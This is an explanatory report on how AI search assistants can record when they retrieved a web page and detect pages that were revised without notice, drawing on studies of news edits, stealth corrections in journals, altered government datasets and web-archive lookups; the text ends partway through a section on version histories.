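# Training AI assistants to report retrieval dates and flag silently revised sources

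## The dates a web source carries and what silent revision does to them

A search assistant is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can search the web or open pages before it answers. Its answers usually come with citations, and a reader who sees a date beside a citation will naturally assume the cited text was written on that date. This assumption can be wrong because website owners can rewrite a page without updating its date, or update the date when the text hasn't changed. The assistant may also be reading a copy that a server stored weeks earlier.

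An assistant trained to report retrieval dates and flag silently revised sources tells the reader what day its copy of a page came from the live web, and adds a one-sentence warning when the page's date and text disagree. Few researchers have studied this behaviour as a whole, so much of the evidence comes from related work, such as research on scientific publishing and on how language models handle conflicting dates.

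### How a search assistant works

When a user asks about something recent or changeable, such as a price, the model writes a search query, and a search service runs it against an index, a stored catalogue of web pages. The service returns a list of results. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for a tool from Amazon's cloud business, lists a title, an address and a snippet of text for each one. If the snippets don't give enough information, the model can open a page or look for a phrase within it, which OpenAI's *Web search* treats as separate actions. The software adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model can search and read several times within one request before giving a final answer with cited sources.

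The model may not receive the current version of a page, and providers differ in when they use stored copies. OpenAI gives its tool live access by default and lets developers restrict it to stored content. The tool described in Google's *URL context* tries a stored copy first and fetches the live page only if the index has none. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index may not be up to date. AWS serves both search results and full pages from a stored copy of the web, for now even to customers who have granted permission for outside access. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that the tool stores pages for reuse and may not return the latest version. A later version of the tool has an option to bypass the stored copy, according to Anthropic's *Tool reference*.

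Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), an article from a company that resells Anthropic's products, describes a case in which Claude gave apparently outdated figures. The author asked Claude about the limits of a new table feature in the messaging program Slack. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation, but the author found 201 rows and 20,000 characters on that page. Other models gave the same wrong figures. The author thinks the most likely cause is a stored copy of the page, which fits the symptoms, though the article doesn't show the copy itself.

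Dates get lost between the search and the answer. Each result in Anthropic's search tool has a field for the page's age, defined as "When the site was last updated", and Anthropic's fetch tool adds a retrieval timestamp, but the sample citations for both tools omit these dates. Citation records from OpenAI, Google and AWS contain an address, a title and the position of the supported passage in the answer, but no date field. Readers see a date only if the model writes one into its answer, and it may be the wrong one. A sample answer from AWS opens with "As of July 30, 2026", although the request allowed only stored content. That is presumably the date of the answer, and the stored copies could be older.

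### Five times that can differ

This section and later ones use an invented example. A transit operator's page is headed "Published 3 March 2026". It gives a fare of 2.90 euros and mentions a decision made in October 2026. A snapshot, which is a stored copy of the page from a known time, was taken on 10 March 2026 and gives a fare of 2.60 euros. On 20 November 2026 a user asks what a ticket costs, and the assistant fetches the live page.

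| Time | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date | The publication or "last updated" date that a page gives for itself | 3 March 2026 |
| Revision date | The day on which the text of the page last changed | Unknown, but no earlier than October 2026 |
| Retrieval date | The day on which the assistant's copy came from the live page | 20 November 2026 |
| Question date | The date that the user's question is about | 20 November 2026 |
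| Validity period | The time during which a claim is true in the world | For the 2.90 fare, start and end both unknown |

The stated date is the publisher's own account. Publishers often give it both in a visible line and in the page's code, which has separate fields for the date of publication and the date of the last change. Google asks them to make the visible date match the code. Beside a search result, Google may show a "byline date", its estimate of when the page was published or significantly updated. It bases this estimate on several signals because any one of them can be wrong. The date in search results may therefore be neither the date on the page nor the day the text changed.

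A retrieval date can be much later than a revision date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference, calling the retrieval date the "collection date". If a version of a page has the revision date *v* and someone collects it on day *r*, then *r* ≥ *v*, and collecting it later does not update its text. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the ice hockey player Jordan Harris's Wikipedia page from 30 August 2024 lists him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a version from 8 July 2025 lists him with the Boston Bruins. Anyone who fetches the 2024 version today gets a new retrieval date and the old team. A tool can also retrieve an older version after a newer one, for example by fetching an outdated mirror of a page today when it already holds a newer official version from yesterday. Language models do make mistakes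 with such dates.

The question date, which Oh and colleagues define as the time the question is about, is also separate from the day the user asks it. The version of a page that suits a question about time *t* is then the latest one with *v* ≤ *t*, though they acknowledge that even this version may be wrong about the world. If the transit user asks in November what a ticket cost in April, the retrieval date of the live page is still 20 November, but the question date is in April, so the snapshot of 10 March is a better source than the live page.

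The closest concept in the literature to the validity period is the "duration" of a fact, which Zhang and Choi (2023) define in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* as the length of time the fact remained true. Their example is the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens, which has a duration of four years. They were concerned with models that answer from old training data, so they compare the duration *d* with the gap *m* between the model's training and the user's question, and lower the model's confidence when *m* > *d*.

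This leaves out the date the fact became true, a simplification that Zhang and Choi acknowledge and that can lead to errors. The Athens statement became true in 2004, and a text from 2007 could still repeat it correctly. By 2009 that text was only two years old, less than the statement's four-year duration, but the 2008 Beijing games had already made the statement false. A claim that becomes true at time *s* and has duration *d* is valid from *s* to *s* + *d*, and the question date has to fall within that period.

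None of the other four times determines the validity period. The page as described does not show when the operator in the example raised the fare, which could have been on the day of the October decision, on some later day, or in June for other reasons.

### What a bare citation gets wrong

Suppose the assistant answers that a ticket costs 2.90 euros and cites the operator's page with its stated date, 3 March 2026. The link works and the figure is on the page. The reader would conclude that the operator listed a fare of 2.90 euros in March, but the snapshot from a week after the stated date shows 2.60. An employer who used the answer to refund March tickets would overpay by 30 cents per ticket.

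The same citation also makes the current fare look less reliable than it is. A reader in late November will think the information is more than eight months old and may reasonably wonder whether the fare has since gone up. But the page reports an October decision, so somebody must have edited it in October or November, at most 50 days before the assistant fetched it. The fare on the page could have been changed from 2.60 to 2.90 at any point after 10 March, not necessarily in that edit, but the fact that such a recent editor left 2.90 in place is some reason to believe it. A reader who relies on the stated date will therefore be too sure that the fare was 2.90 in March, not sure enough that it is 2.90 in November, and unaware that it rose.

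### Claims about the world and claims about the source

A citation can support a claim about the world ("this is true now") or a claim about the source ("this source said so on that date"). Ordinarily the two claims go together, so nobody needs to separate them. Database designers did have to, and some databases record two periods for every fact: when it was true in the world and when the database contained it. If a man moves house in August and tells the registry in December, then in October he lives at the new address but the registry still has the old one. An auditor may need to know where he lived in October or what address the registry had for him then.

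A silent revision is a change to a page's substance that the page does not disclose. It can make the page better evidence for one of the two kinds of claim and worse evidence for the other. After the operator's edit, the page is better evidence of today's fare than it was in the spring, but worse evidence of what the operator told passengers on 3 March, because the date at the top no longer applies to the text below it. The improvement depends on the edit being good. An editor can also introduce a mistake or remove a statement that has become embarrassing, which makes the page worse evidence for both kinds of claim.

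A commuter only needs to know what is true about the world, but scholars often need just as much to know what the source said, because other people have already relied on the earlier text. René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher who found that a journal had altered a paper without notice, objected on these grounds in Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), saying that a critical reader needs to "know what has happened".

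The claim "A ticket costs 2.90 euros" will become false at the next fare rise, but "On 20 November 2026 the operator's page gave a fare of 2.90 euros" will still be true. The assistant needs the retrieval date to write the second sentence. Its own tool can record that date, whereas it depends on the publisher for the stated date. Anthropic defines its retrieval timestamp as the time "when the content was retrieved", which for a cached page could mean the original download or the later request. In this report, "retrieval date" means only the day of the original download.

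### Four kinds of mismatch

A page's date, its text and the facts it describes can fail to match in four ways, each of which needs different treatment. The table gives an example of each, using the invented transit page.

| Kind | Change to the substance | What the page discloses | The transit page on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent revision | Yes | Nothing | 2.90 euros under "Published 3 March 2026" |
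| Disclosed correction | Yes | What changed, and ideally why | 2.90 euros, with a note that the fare was 2.60 until October |
| Re-dating | No | A newer date that suggests a change | 2.60 euros under "Updated 15 November 2026" |
| Unchanged page that has gone out of date | No | Its original date, correctly | 2.60 euros under "Published 3 March 2026", while passengers pay 2.90 |

Scientific publishing has the most precise vocabulary for silent revision. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) defines a stealth correction as at least one change that a publisher makes to an article after publication without a correction note or any other indicator. Silent revision applies the same idea to web pages in general, but only to changes of substance, so fixing a typo does not count. Pages whose "last updated" date changes with no explanation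 are a grey area. The new date is arguably an "indicator" in the sense that Aquarius and colleagues intend, but it shows only that something changed. It is hard to establish how often publishers change pages silently, because these edits leave no trace on the page.

A disclosed correction lets the reader reconstruct both versions. According to Physics World, the standard practice in journals is to add a notice explaining what changed and why. One paper in the Retraction Watch report was changed silently and only later given such a notice. Aquarius noticed the change and wrote on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, that he could find no erratum or log entry. He also informed the publisher, Elsevier, and in July the journal issued a corrigendum, a formal notice of correction. Until then, readers could not learn from the journal's page that an earlier version had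 existed.

Re-dating gives a page a newer stated date without changing its substance. In advice to news publishers, Google (2019) accepts a fresh date and time on an article that has changed substantially, but tells them "don't artificially freshen a story" without significant new information or some other compelling reason. It also tells them not to make a very slightly updated copy of a story, delete the original and redirect readers to the copy. Both practices put a recent date on an old claim, so an assistant that prefers recent sources will rank it too high.

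A page that nobody has edited is the least deceptive of the four, since its stated date is accurate. But the facts have changed since then, and the text doesn't show it. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) isolates this situation in test documents for language models. Each document has to read as authoritative for its time, and a quality check rejects any that carries a label such as "archived" or "outdated". Only the date shows that the document's answer is old, so a model that ignores the date will repeat the old answer.

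An assistant therefore cannot judge these pages by their stated dates alone. The untouched transit page and the silently revised page are both headed "Published 3 March 2026", but the first gives an outdated fare of 2.60 euros and the second gives the current fare of 2.90. An assistant that distrusts old dates would discount both, including the one that is correct. An assistant that prefers the newest date would choose the re-dated page, which gives the outdated 2.60. To tell the pages apart, the assistant needs other evidence, such as the mention of an October decision in the text or the snapshot of 10 March.

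## How often sources are changed without notice

The best measurements of unannounced changes come from news sites, where researchers can save an article on the day it appears and compare it with a later copy. Researchers have studied other kinds of sources less systematically, and some of the best-known figures for those sources are not rates.

### News articles

In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues tracked 608,723 articles from 17 news publishers, most of them American, over nine months. Their software stored each article as soon as it appeared and again at the end of the collection period. The text of 166,712 articles, or 27%, had changed in between.

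The researchers then looked for signs of the change on the page and found one on 40.5% of the changed articles, usually just the word "Updated" next to the date. On average, fewer than 5% had an editor's note or another explicit correction. About 99,000 articles, 16% of the whole collection, changed with no such sign. A new timestamp alone did not count, since readers would have to remember the old one to notice. CNN put explicit notes on 25% of its changed articles, while the researchers found none at the BBC or the Daily Mail. They searched for keywords in each article's first and last paragraphs, so they may have missed notes elsewhere on the page.

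Many of the edits were trivial. The researchers judged 50 changed paragraphs from each publisher by hand. Averaged across the 17 publishers, 59% of these paragraphs meant the same as before and 10% had changed significantly. The rest fell in between or were part of running coverage. The researchers also gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, 500 pairs of paragraphs per publisher and asked whether the new version followed from the old one. It answered no for about 22% of the pairs. This is a looser test of importance, because a new quotation alone can make a paragraph fail. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In a report on the war in Ukraine, The New York Times changed one word, "western" to "eastern", which reversed the side of the Dnipro river that Russian officials were moving 60,000 people to.

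Among publishers that display both publication and update times, most edited articles changed within a couple of days of publication. Later edits were slightly more likely to alter the meaning. In those edits, 22% of the changed paragraphs did not follow from the originals, compared with 18% for edits in the first two days. About two months after publishing an article on interest rates, the New York Times removed three paragraphs, including one that gave the average mortgage rate, with no sign of the change except the timestamp.

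For *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant*, Guo, Kondracki and colleagues followed 411,070 articles from 19 outlets between March and August 2021, revisiting each for two days. The headline changed at least once on 7.5% of them, and over 90% of the changes came within ten hours. About one change in ten was close to a complete rewrite, by an automatic measure of similarity. Smaller changes could matter too. One outlet changed its headline about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from "Ineffective Against Delta", a Covid variant, to "May Be Less Effective".

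Headline changes ranged from about one per 100 articles at National Review to 44 per 100 at BuzzFeed. The paper presents these figures as shares of articles, but they add up to the total number of changes, which includes repeated changes to some articles.

The old headlines kept circulating on Twitter. Guo and colleagues found 5,384 tweets in which publishers had linked to articles whose headlines later changed. Publishers could not edit these tweets and deleted only 0.15% of them, or about eight. Users did most of their sharing in the first ten hours, so later corrections reached few of them. Twitter's link previews also showed the old headline for about a week, because the site stored a copy of each page's title.

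### Why editors leave updates unmarked

Philip Corbett, then standards editor at the New York Times, defended unmarked updates in an interview for *Memory Holes and Permanent Errors*, a Reynolds Journalism Institute white paper on archiving online news. He said that the newsroom revises a huge share of its articles during the day, and that readers who arrive at three in the afternoon "really don't care what we told readers" at ten in the morning. He thought notes on every change would mostly serve journalists, media critics and academics. The volume of changes is a problem. The Times's initial report on the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, went through 19 versions in under four days. Even Margaret Sullivan, who criticised unmarked edits as the Times's public editor, conceded that nearly every article would need a note.

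The critics object mainly to edits that alter an article's tone or meaning. Sullivan discussed an article on Bernie Sanders that editors had made more sceptical of his prospects after publication. She argued that, breaking news aside, digital platforms "are not a test run". Her successor, Liz Spayd, compared such edits to a doctor who discusses troubling test results with a patient, then mails a revised interpretation without pointing out what changed. Hjalmar Gislason, a software executive and media chairman, objected on practical grounds that two readers can disagree about what an article said and both be right.

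Corbett's argument is sound for a reader who wants the latest facts, but not for one checking a citation. It also doesn't cover factual errors, which some publications fix silently too. In a 2010 Columbia Journalism Review survey of 665 magazines, 45% corrected factual errors online without alerting readers.

The Los Angeles Times marks updates with a line giving the time. When it corrects an error, it usually leaves the original text in place and adds a correction notice. This preserves the record, but an assistant that takes the incorrect sentence from the article and misses the notice will repeat the error.

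### Scientific papers

The evidence for scientific journals is a list of cases. In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024) listed 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, that had changed without a notice. They found some themselves and took others from social media and from PubPeer, where they searched for phrases such as "no erratum". According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*, 92 of the cases involved figures, data or text. The others concerned authors, ethics and conflict-of-interest statements, or the editorial record. Some publishers had altered publication dates, so a journal's stated date is not always reliable. After the researchers began publicizing the cases, 17 papers went back to their original version, 11 were retracted, nine received an expression of concern and five received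 an official correction notice.

In February 2026 Aquarius and colleagues added 32 cases, for a total of 163. Sixteen of the new cases are articles that the publisher MDPI had moved out of special issues edited by one of their own authors. A directory of open-access journals limits the share of such articles in an issue, and Aquarius and colleagues think MDPI was trying to stay under the limit. MDPI denies that moving an article is a stealth correction. These moves would hardly matter to someone asking what a paper found. Three new cases at Elsevier are more serious because they involved replaced images. Elsevier had told the researchers that it does "not correct articles without a formal notice". All three articles were later retracted, but only 4 to 12 months after someone had noticed the change.

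This evidence doesn't give a rate, because a rate requires checking a defined set of papers, like the 608,723 news articles, and Aquarius and colleagues had only the cases that people happened to notice. Some changes are easier to notice than others. *Academ-AI* (2024) describes papers that contained "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, until the phrase disappeared without a formal correction. In one of them, a statement about the use of AI replaced the phrase and then disappeared as well. A stray button label in a scientific paper is easy to notice, and so is its removal, but few readers would spot a changed number in a table.

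In Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles*, Aquarius says, "We don't know how often this happens because it's done secretly". The total of 163 is therefore a minimum count. It also doesn't show that such corrections are becoming more common, although Physics World's headline referred to a "growing trend". The 16 MDPI cases, for example, were already on record in August 2024 but came too late for the first list.

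### Cited web pages

Studies of content drift, the change in a page after someone has cited it, start from a defined sample. The largest, *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016), began with 1,059,742 links to ordinary web pages in scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. To establish what each page said when it was cited, the researchers searched web archives for one snapshot from just before the article's publication and one from just after. They kept the link only if the two texts matched on every similarity measure they used. In August 2015 they compared these snapshots with the live pages.

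The researchers could make the comparison for 241,091 links, and 76% of the pages had changed, counting any difference in the text that their measures could detect. The most frequently cited addresses were home pages, such as that of the R programming language, with 6,697 links, and a single new announcement makes a home page count as changed. The researchers also tried a looser threshold, which treated a page as stable if its similarity score was above 80 out of 100. By that standard, 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 had remained stable, depending on the collection of articles, compared with 40% to 60% of those cited in 2009.

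The sample included only pages with matching archive snapshots. This excluded pages that were already changing around the time of citation, so the remaining pages were probably more stable than average. It also excluded pages that no archive had stored.

Massicotte and Botter (2017), in *Reference Rot in the Repository*, checked a smaller sample by hand, which let them sort the changes by type. In the summer of 2016, they visited 990 working links from 49 doctoral dissertations submitted at Concordia University in Montreal between 2011 and 2015. They compared the pages with archived copies where these existed, and otherwise relied on dates on the page and the text around the link in the dissertation. About half of the links (492) showed some drift.

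| What had happened to the page | Links | Share of all 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned but recognisable | 179 | 18% |
| Mixed or uncertain, including faulty archived copies | 148 | 15% |
| Original content lost, for example because the domain had been sold | 54 | 5% |
| Major change, but content still findable | 42 | 4% |
| Replaced by the site's own "page not found" message | 35 | 4% |
| Continually updated site, such as Wikipedia | 34 | 3% |

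The largest group consists mostly of redesigned pages, so its size is little indication of how often claims changed. An assistant would recognise most of the lost pages, since a domain for sale or an error message doesn't resemble the cited source. Pages that still look right but contain different information are the main problem. Major changes account for only 4% of the links, though some of the uncertain cases may belong in that group.

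Macgregor and Davidson (2025), who cited both drift studies, found in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* that more than a fifth of Europe's online research repositories were dead. Unlike drift, a dead link alerts the reader to a problem. Drift isn't always silent revision, however, and neither Jones and colleagues nor Massicotte and Botter recorded whether the changed pages disclosed their changes.

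### Government datasets

On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column in a dataset on veterans' health care from "gender" to "sex". It had not modified the dataset since publishing it in 2022, and the change log was still empty on 1 May. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) used this example to introduce a wider check in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, published in *The Lancet*. A January 2025 presidential directive telling agencies to remove messages promoting "gender ideology" may explain the edits, but the agencies had not confirmed this.

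beSpacific's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation* quotes at length from a study by Freilich and Kesselheim of datasets in three agencies' inventories that had been modified between 20 January and 25 March 2025. They excluded datasets routinely updated at least monthly and those without an archived copy. They compared the remaining 232 with the archived versions and found substantial wording changes in 114 (49%). In 106 of these, "gender" had become "sex". The change was logged or otherwise indicated for only 15 of the 114.

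The 49% covers only datasets that agencies had recently modified, so the share for all federal health data must be lower unless agencies also altered many datasets without recording a modification. The study compared only words, so it can't show whether anyone altered the numbers. Changed labels can still cause errors, because researchers who trust a column's title will go wrong if the data underneath measure something else, as Freilich explains in The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. In a quarter of the altered datasets, however, the edit made the labels more consistent, because the data already used "sex" elsewhere.

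Some datasets went offline and came back changed. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, an earlier paper that Freilich co-wrote, counted 203 datasets that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed between 21 January and 11 February 2025, 13% of its online total. One of them, on deaths from heart disease, returned after ten days with "gender" replaced by "sex". A user who missed those ten days would have had no reason to suspect an edit. KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data*, a review of health datasets as of August 2025, found that most changes it identified were removals of data or variables, particularly on race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity.

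### Re-dating

Publishers can put a newer date on an unchanged page by accident or on purpose. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues suspect that some news sites add an "Updated" tag automatically whenever the body of an article changes, in which case fixing a comma would be enough to trigger it. Publishers also have a commercial motive, because people searching for current information tend to choose recent pages, and assistants that favour newer dates strengthen that motive. Google warns publishers against artificially freshening stories, which suggests that some have tried it.

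It is much less clear how many updates are cosmetic. On some of the sites that Tsoukaladelis and colleagues studied, most articles carried an "Updated" tag whether or not the researchers had detected a change. They suggest that the undetected edits may have involved details such as spacing, which their software ignored. They don't report how many articles had the tag but no detected change, so we can't calculate a rate from their study.

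Two other figures suggest that sources often get new dates with little new substance. Researchers judged changed news paragraphs by hand and found that 59% meant the same as before. Of the 232 federal datasets with a recent modification, 118 had no substantial changes in wording, though some may have received new numbers. Neither figure shows that a publisher meant to mislead anyone.

A new date can mislead readers even when an article has actually been edited. When the New York Times cut three paragraphs from its interest-rate article and moved the timestamp forward by about two months, the unchanged paragraphs also appeared newer. The page did not show whether an editor had rechecked them.

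### The chance that a page has been silently revised

By a rough estimate, 3% to 6% of news articles undergo a material change without an explanation. About 27% of articles changed, and roughly 95% of those, or 26% of all articles, had no explicit note. The 3% estimate assumes that one changed article in ten contains a significant edit, in line with the paragraphs judged by hand. The 6% estimate uses the GPT-3 figure of 22% instead.

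Both results could be too low, because an article with several changed paragraphs has several chances of containing a significant edit. They could also be too high, because editors are presumably more likely to add a note when a change is significant. Both results include articles with only an "Updated" tag, which shows that something changed but not what.

Even a correct rate of unannounced edits would not directly give the rate of wrong answers. Most edits come within two days, so an assistant that opens a month-old article will usually get the final text under a date that is only slightly too early. That error matters when a user asks what the newspaper reported on the first morning, but rarely when they ask about the present. Late edits are less common but more harmful, because they can make the stated date wrong by months.

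The estimate is not a reliable guide to other kinds of page. The 163 stealth corrections don't give the probability that a scientific paper has been changed without notice, and the drift studies give a probability of change, but not of undisclosed change. In the *Lancet* sample, 99 of 232 datasets (43%) had substantial unlogged changes of wording, but that figure applies to recently modified datasets during a few weeks of unusual political pressure.

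These samples also differ from what people ask search assistants about. They contain news articles, scholarly papers, pages that scholars cited and health datasets, but no systematic sample of price lists, product documentation or company policies. Owners of such pages often have to replace old information to keep them useful, and they may see no reason to announce it. Silent revision may well be more common there than in news, but the evidence here doesn't establish that. An assistant therefore has no measured rate for the transit operator's fare page and must rely on what it can learn about that page, for instance from archived copies.

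## Checking a page's dates and detecting a revision

To check a page for revisions, an assistant collects every date attached to it, then looks for evidence that the text is newer than those dates. This evidence can come from the text itself, web archives, the site's version history, records from earlier visits, and other pages that quote the old wording.

### Who sets each date

| Date | Who sets it | How it can mislead |
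|---|---|---|
| Visible date | The author or the site's publishing software | It can stay the same after an edit, or change without one |
| `datePublished` and `dateModified`, fields in the page's code | Usually the publishing software | A corrected comma can update `dateModified`, and moving the site to new software can reset both |
| `Last-Modified`, a header that accompanies the page | The web server | Many pages lack it, and on some it is just the time of the request |
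| `lastmod` in the sitemap, a site's list of its pages for search engines | Usually the publishing software | Some sites give every page the date on which they rebuilt the list |
| Page age in a search result | The search company | It may be missing, or may repeat a wrong date from the page |
| Time of the tool call | The assistant's own software | It is later than the retrieval date if the tool returned a stored copy |

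The visible date, the fields in the code, the header and the sitemap all come from the publisher, often from the same software, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right. If an editor changes a fare and the software doesn't update the date, several of them may still show 3 March. Disagreement is more useful, since a `dateModified` value from October on a page with a visible March date suggests that somebody edited the page in October, although it doesn't show which sentence changed.

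`Last-Modified` is most reliable for a page that the server stores as an ordinary file. The server then normally sends the time the file last changed, so editing the text automatically updates the date. A value of 3 March would be good evidence that nobody has changed the fare since. But many sites build each page from a database when a visitor requests it, and their servers may omit the header or send the current time.

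A page's own dates can be wrong by years. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. They point out that such a page can get past software that double-checks search results by reading the date on each page.

The model may not see all of these dates. The sample result in Anthropic's fetch documentation contains the page's address, title, text and retrieval time, but no server headers. The text is plain, so it probably also omits the date fields in the page's code. A developer who wants the model to compare the dates would need a tool that passes them on.

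### What search and fetch tools return

Few tools supply both a page's date and the time they fetched their copy. Brave, which has its own search index, includes fields in its news results for the page's age, taken from the source page, and for when Brave last fetched the page. The other tools' documentation describes less.

| Tool | Date of the page | Time of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Brave news search | Age found on the source page | Time of the last fetch |
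| Anthropic web search | When the site was last updated | None |
| Anthropic web fetch | None | Retrieval timestamp |
| OpenAI web search | None in the citation | None in the citation |
| Google URL context | None in the citation | None in the citation |
| AWS Web Search | None | None |

Even the documented fields can be empty. In Spring, a programming framework that passes on Anthropic's search results, the page age can be missing (*Record Class AnthropicWebSearchResult*). Some specialised crawling services record when they copied a page. Oh and colleagues name Diffbot, which has a crawl timestamp, and Firecrawl, whose change-tracking feature reports when it previously visited a page.

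When a tool gives no time for its copy of a page, the time of the assistant's tool call sets only the latest possible retrieval date. Suppose a search company copied a fare page on 25 September, when the fare was still 2.60 euros, and the assistant's tool call on 20 November returns that copy. If the assistant writes that the fare is 2.60 euros "as of 20 November", the date is eight weeks too late and the fare may be wrong. The text can sometimes set the earliest possible date, since a copy that mentions a decision made in October can't date from September.

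Access logs don't establish when a page was fetched. AWS lets customers record who used its search tool and when, but this gives only the time of the call. OpenAI's "live" mode allows the search to reach the live internet but doesn't guarantee that each page came from there.

Developers using Anthropic's fetch tool can turn off stored copies. *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, advises doing so only when users explicitly ask for the latest content or when the source changes quickly, because a fresh fetch takes longer. Prices and fares seem to change quickly enough to qualify. But the setting is part of the tool's configuration, so the developer has to choose it before knowing which pages the model will open. People who use Claude through its website may not have the choice. The Classmethod article on outdated Slack limits describes looking for the setting there and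 not finding it.

### Events later than the stated date

A text that reports an event must have been edited after the event. The assistant can easily check for this because it already has the text.

El Lahib and colleagues used a version of this test to check search engines' date filters, which are commonly used to hide later information when testing forecasting programs on past questions. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages from before each question's opening date. Of the 38,879 pages Google returned, 33% contained information from after that date, as did 34.5% of the 34,454 pages from DuckDuckGo. The share was about 47% for questions from 2021 and 2022 but about 27% for 2025, which fits the idea that pages accumulate later material as they age.

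A third is not the rate of silent revision, because some of these pages may have been new ones that the search engine misdated, and others may have disclosed their updates. One page, a database of missile launches first published in 2017, was meant to change, and its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

In other cases the article hadn't changed. A 2016 article on North Korean missiles had no later information in its main text, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that comments and advertisements can mix old and new material in the same way. The test must therefore ignore everything outside the main text, including the current year in a copyright line.

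Mentions of events after a page's stated date can also cause false alarms. An operator could write in March 2026 that a new line "will open in October". Such a mention is evidence of a later edit only if the text treats the event as past or gives a detail that nobody could have known on the stated date.

Mentions of later events can reveal that a page was revised, but their absence is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Somebody can change a price from 2.60 to 2.90 without mentioning anything that happened since March, and most price changes probably look like that.

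Language models can do this kind of reading fairly well. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each page from 0 to 4 according to how much later information it revealed about the question. On 134 pages, the model's scores matched those of human annotators 76% of the time when the two lowest scores were counted as one, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. But the researchers gave the model the cutoff date and the answer to the question. A search assistant has to identify on its own which events are later than the page's date, and it may have to look up when they happened, especially if they came after the model's training.

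### Asking an archive for an earlier copy

A snapshot can reveal a change that mentions no event. The difficulty is finding one from the right time, because an ordinary web address leads only to the current version of a page. Van de Sompel, Balakireva and colleagues (2009), in *Memento*, proposed a way to add a date to the request. Most public web archives support the resulting Memento protocol. A request for the fare page as of 10 March 2026 works like this:

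1. The assistant's software sends the page's normal address along with a header that gives the date it wants.
2. If the site keeps its own old versions, as Wikipedia does, its server can answer directly. Otherwise the server can redirect the request to an archive, or the software can contact an archive itself.
3. The archive has an address called a TimeGate, which looks through the stored snapshots of that page and selects one close to the requested date.
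4. The archive returns the snapshot with another header, `Memento-Datetime`, which gives the time of capture.

The software has to read that last header, because the nearest snapshot may be months from the requested date. The most useful snapshot for testing a stated date is one taken shortly after it. If that snapshot differs from the live page, the assistant can request later ones to find out when the change happened. With one snapshot a month, three requests would narrow an eight-month interval to about a month, provided the passage changed only once.

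A snapshot shows what the page contained at one moment. Van de Sompel and colleagues included a field for the whole period during which a version was current, but noted that an archive that captures pages from time to time can't fill it in reliably. The fare page could have changed the day after the snapshot, or changed and changed back between two identical snapshots.

#### Gaps between snapshots

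Ainsworth and Nelson (2013), in *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift*, looked for 4,000 web addresses in the Internet Archive, the largest public web archive. They found 59% overall, including 95% of those listed in DMOZ, a volunteer-edited directory, but only 26% of those sampled from search engines. In earlier work that they cite, archives had saved only 15% to 31% of addresses more than once a month. These figures are over a decade old and coverage may well have improved, but it is probably still thinner for obscure pages, such as a small operator's fares.

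Gaps in archive coverage matter most when pages change quickly. Most edits to news articles happen within two days of publication, so an archive that first saves an article a week later will usually have the edited text. The snapshot and the live page will then match even though the publisher revised the article.

#### Archive drift

In archive drift, the snapshot shown moves away from the date the user chose. Ainsworth and Nelson give an example from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public website. They opened a university department's home page from 14 May 2005, followed a link to another page, and got a copy from 22 April. When they followed the link back to the home page, they got a copy from 31 March, 44 days before the one they started with. The site had used the date of each page they viewed as the target date for the next.

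They then ran 200,000 simulated walks through the archive, following up to 50 links in each. Drift grew with the number of links under the Wayback Machine's method, but stayed below 30 days on average with Memento, which sends the original date with every request. An assistant that follows an archived "Fares" link from the operator's home page should also send the original date, and check the fare page's capture date separately.

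#### Vanished archives and blocked crawlers

Archives can move or disappear too. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 snapshots in 17 archives for 14 months. During that time, four archives changed their web addresses without leaving a redirect that software could follow to each snapshot. Those four had held 1,981 of the snapshots, and the researchers classified 537 of these as missing. They never found 20, and the other 517 turned up in the new location with a different capture time, address or server status.

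This count is strict, since a ten-minute difference in capture time was enough for a snapshot to count as missing. Some differences were much larger. After the move, a request to a Canadian government archive for the 8 February 2006 snapshot of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention home page returned a page from 26 October 2006 with different content. An assistant that copied the date from the old snapshot's address would have been wrong by about 260 days.

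A site can also block an archive's crawler, in which case the archive may have no snapshot of the page, or only a snapshot of the error message. Aturban and colleagues found an archived "403 Forbidden" message from the White House website that one archive delivered with the status code for a successful page. An assistant that compared this snapshot with the live site would find entirely different text and could mistake the error for a revision.

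### Version histories, hashes and quotations

A site's own version history is better evidence than an archive because it contains every saved edit and the time of each. On a wiki, an assistant can find which edit introduced a claim and when. But few companies publish such a history for their price lists.

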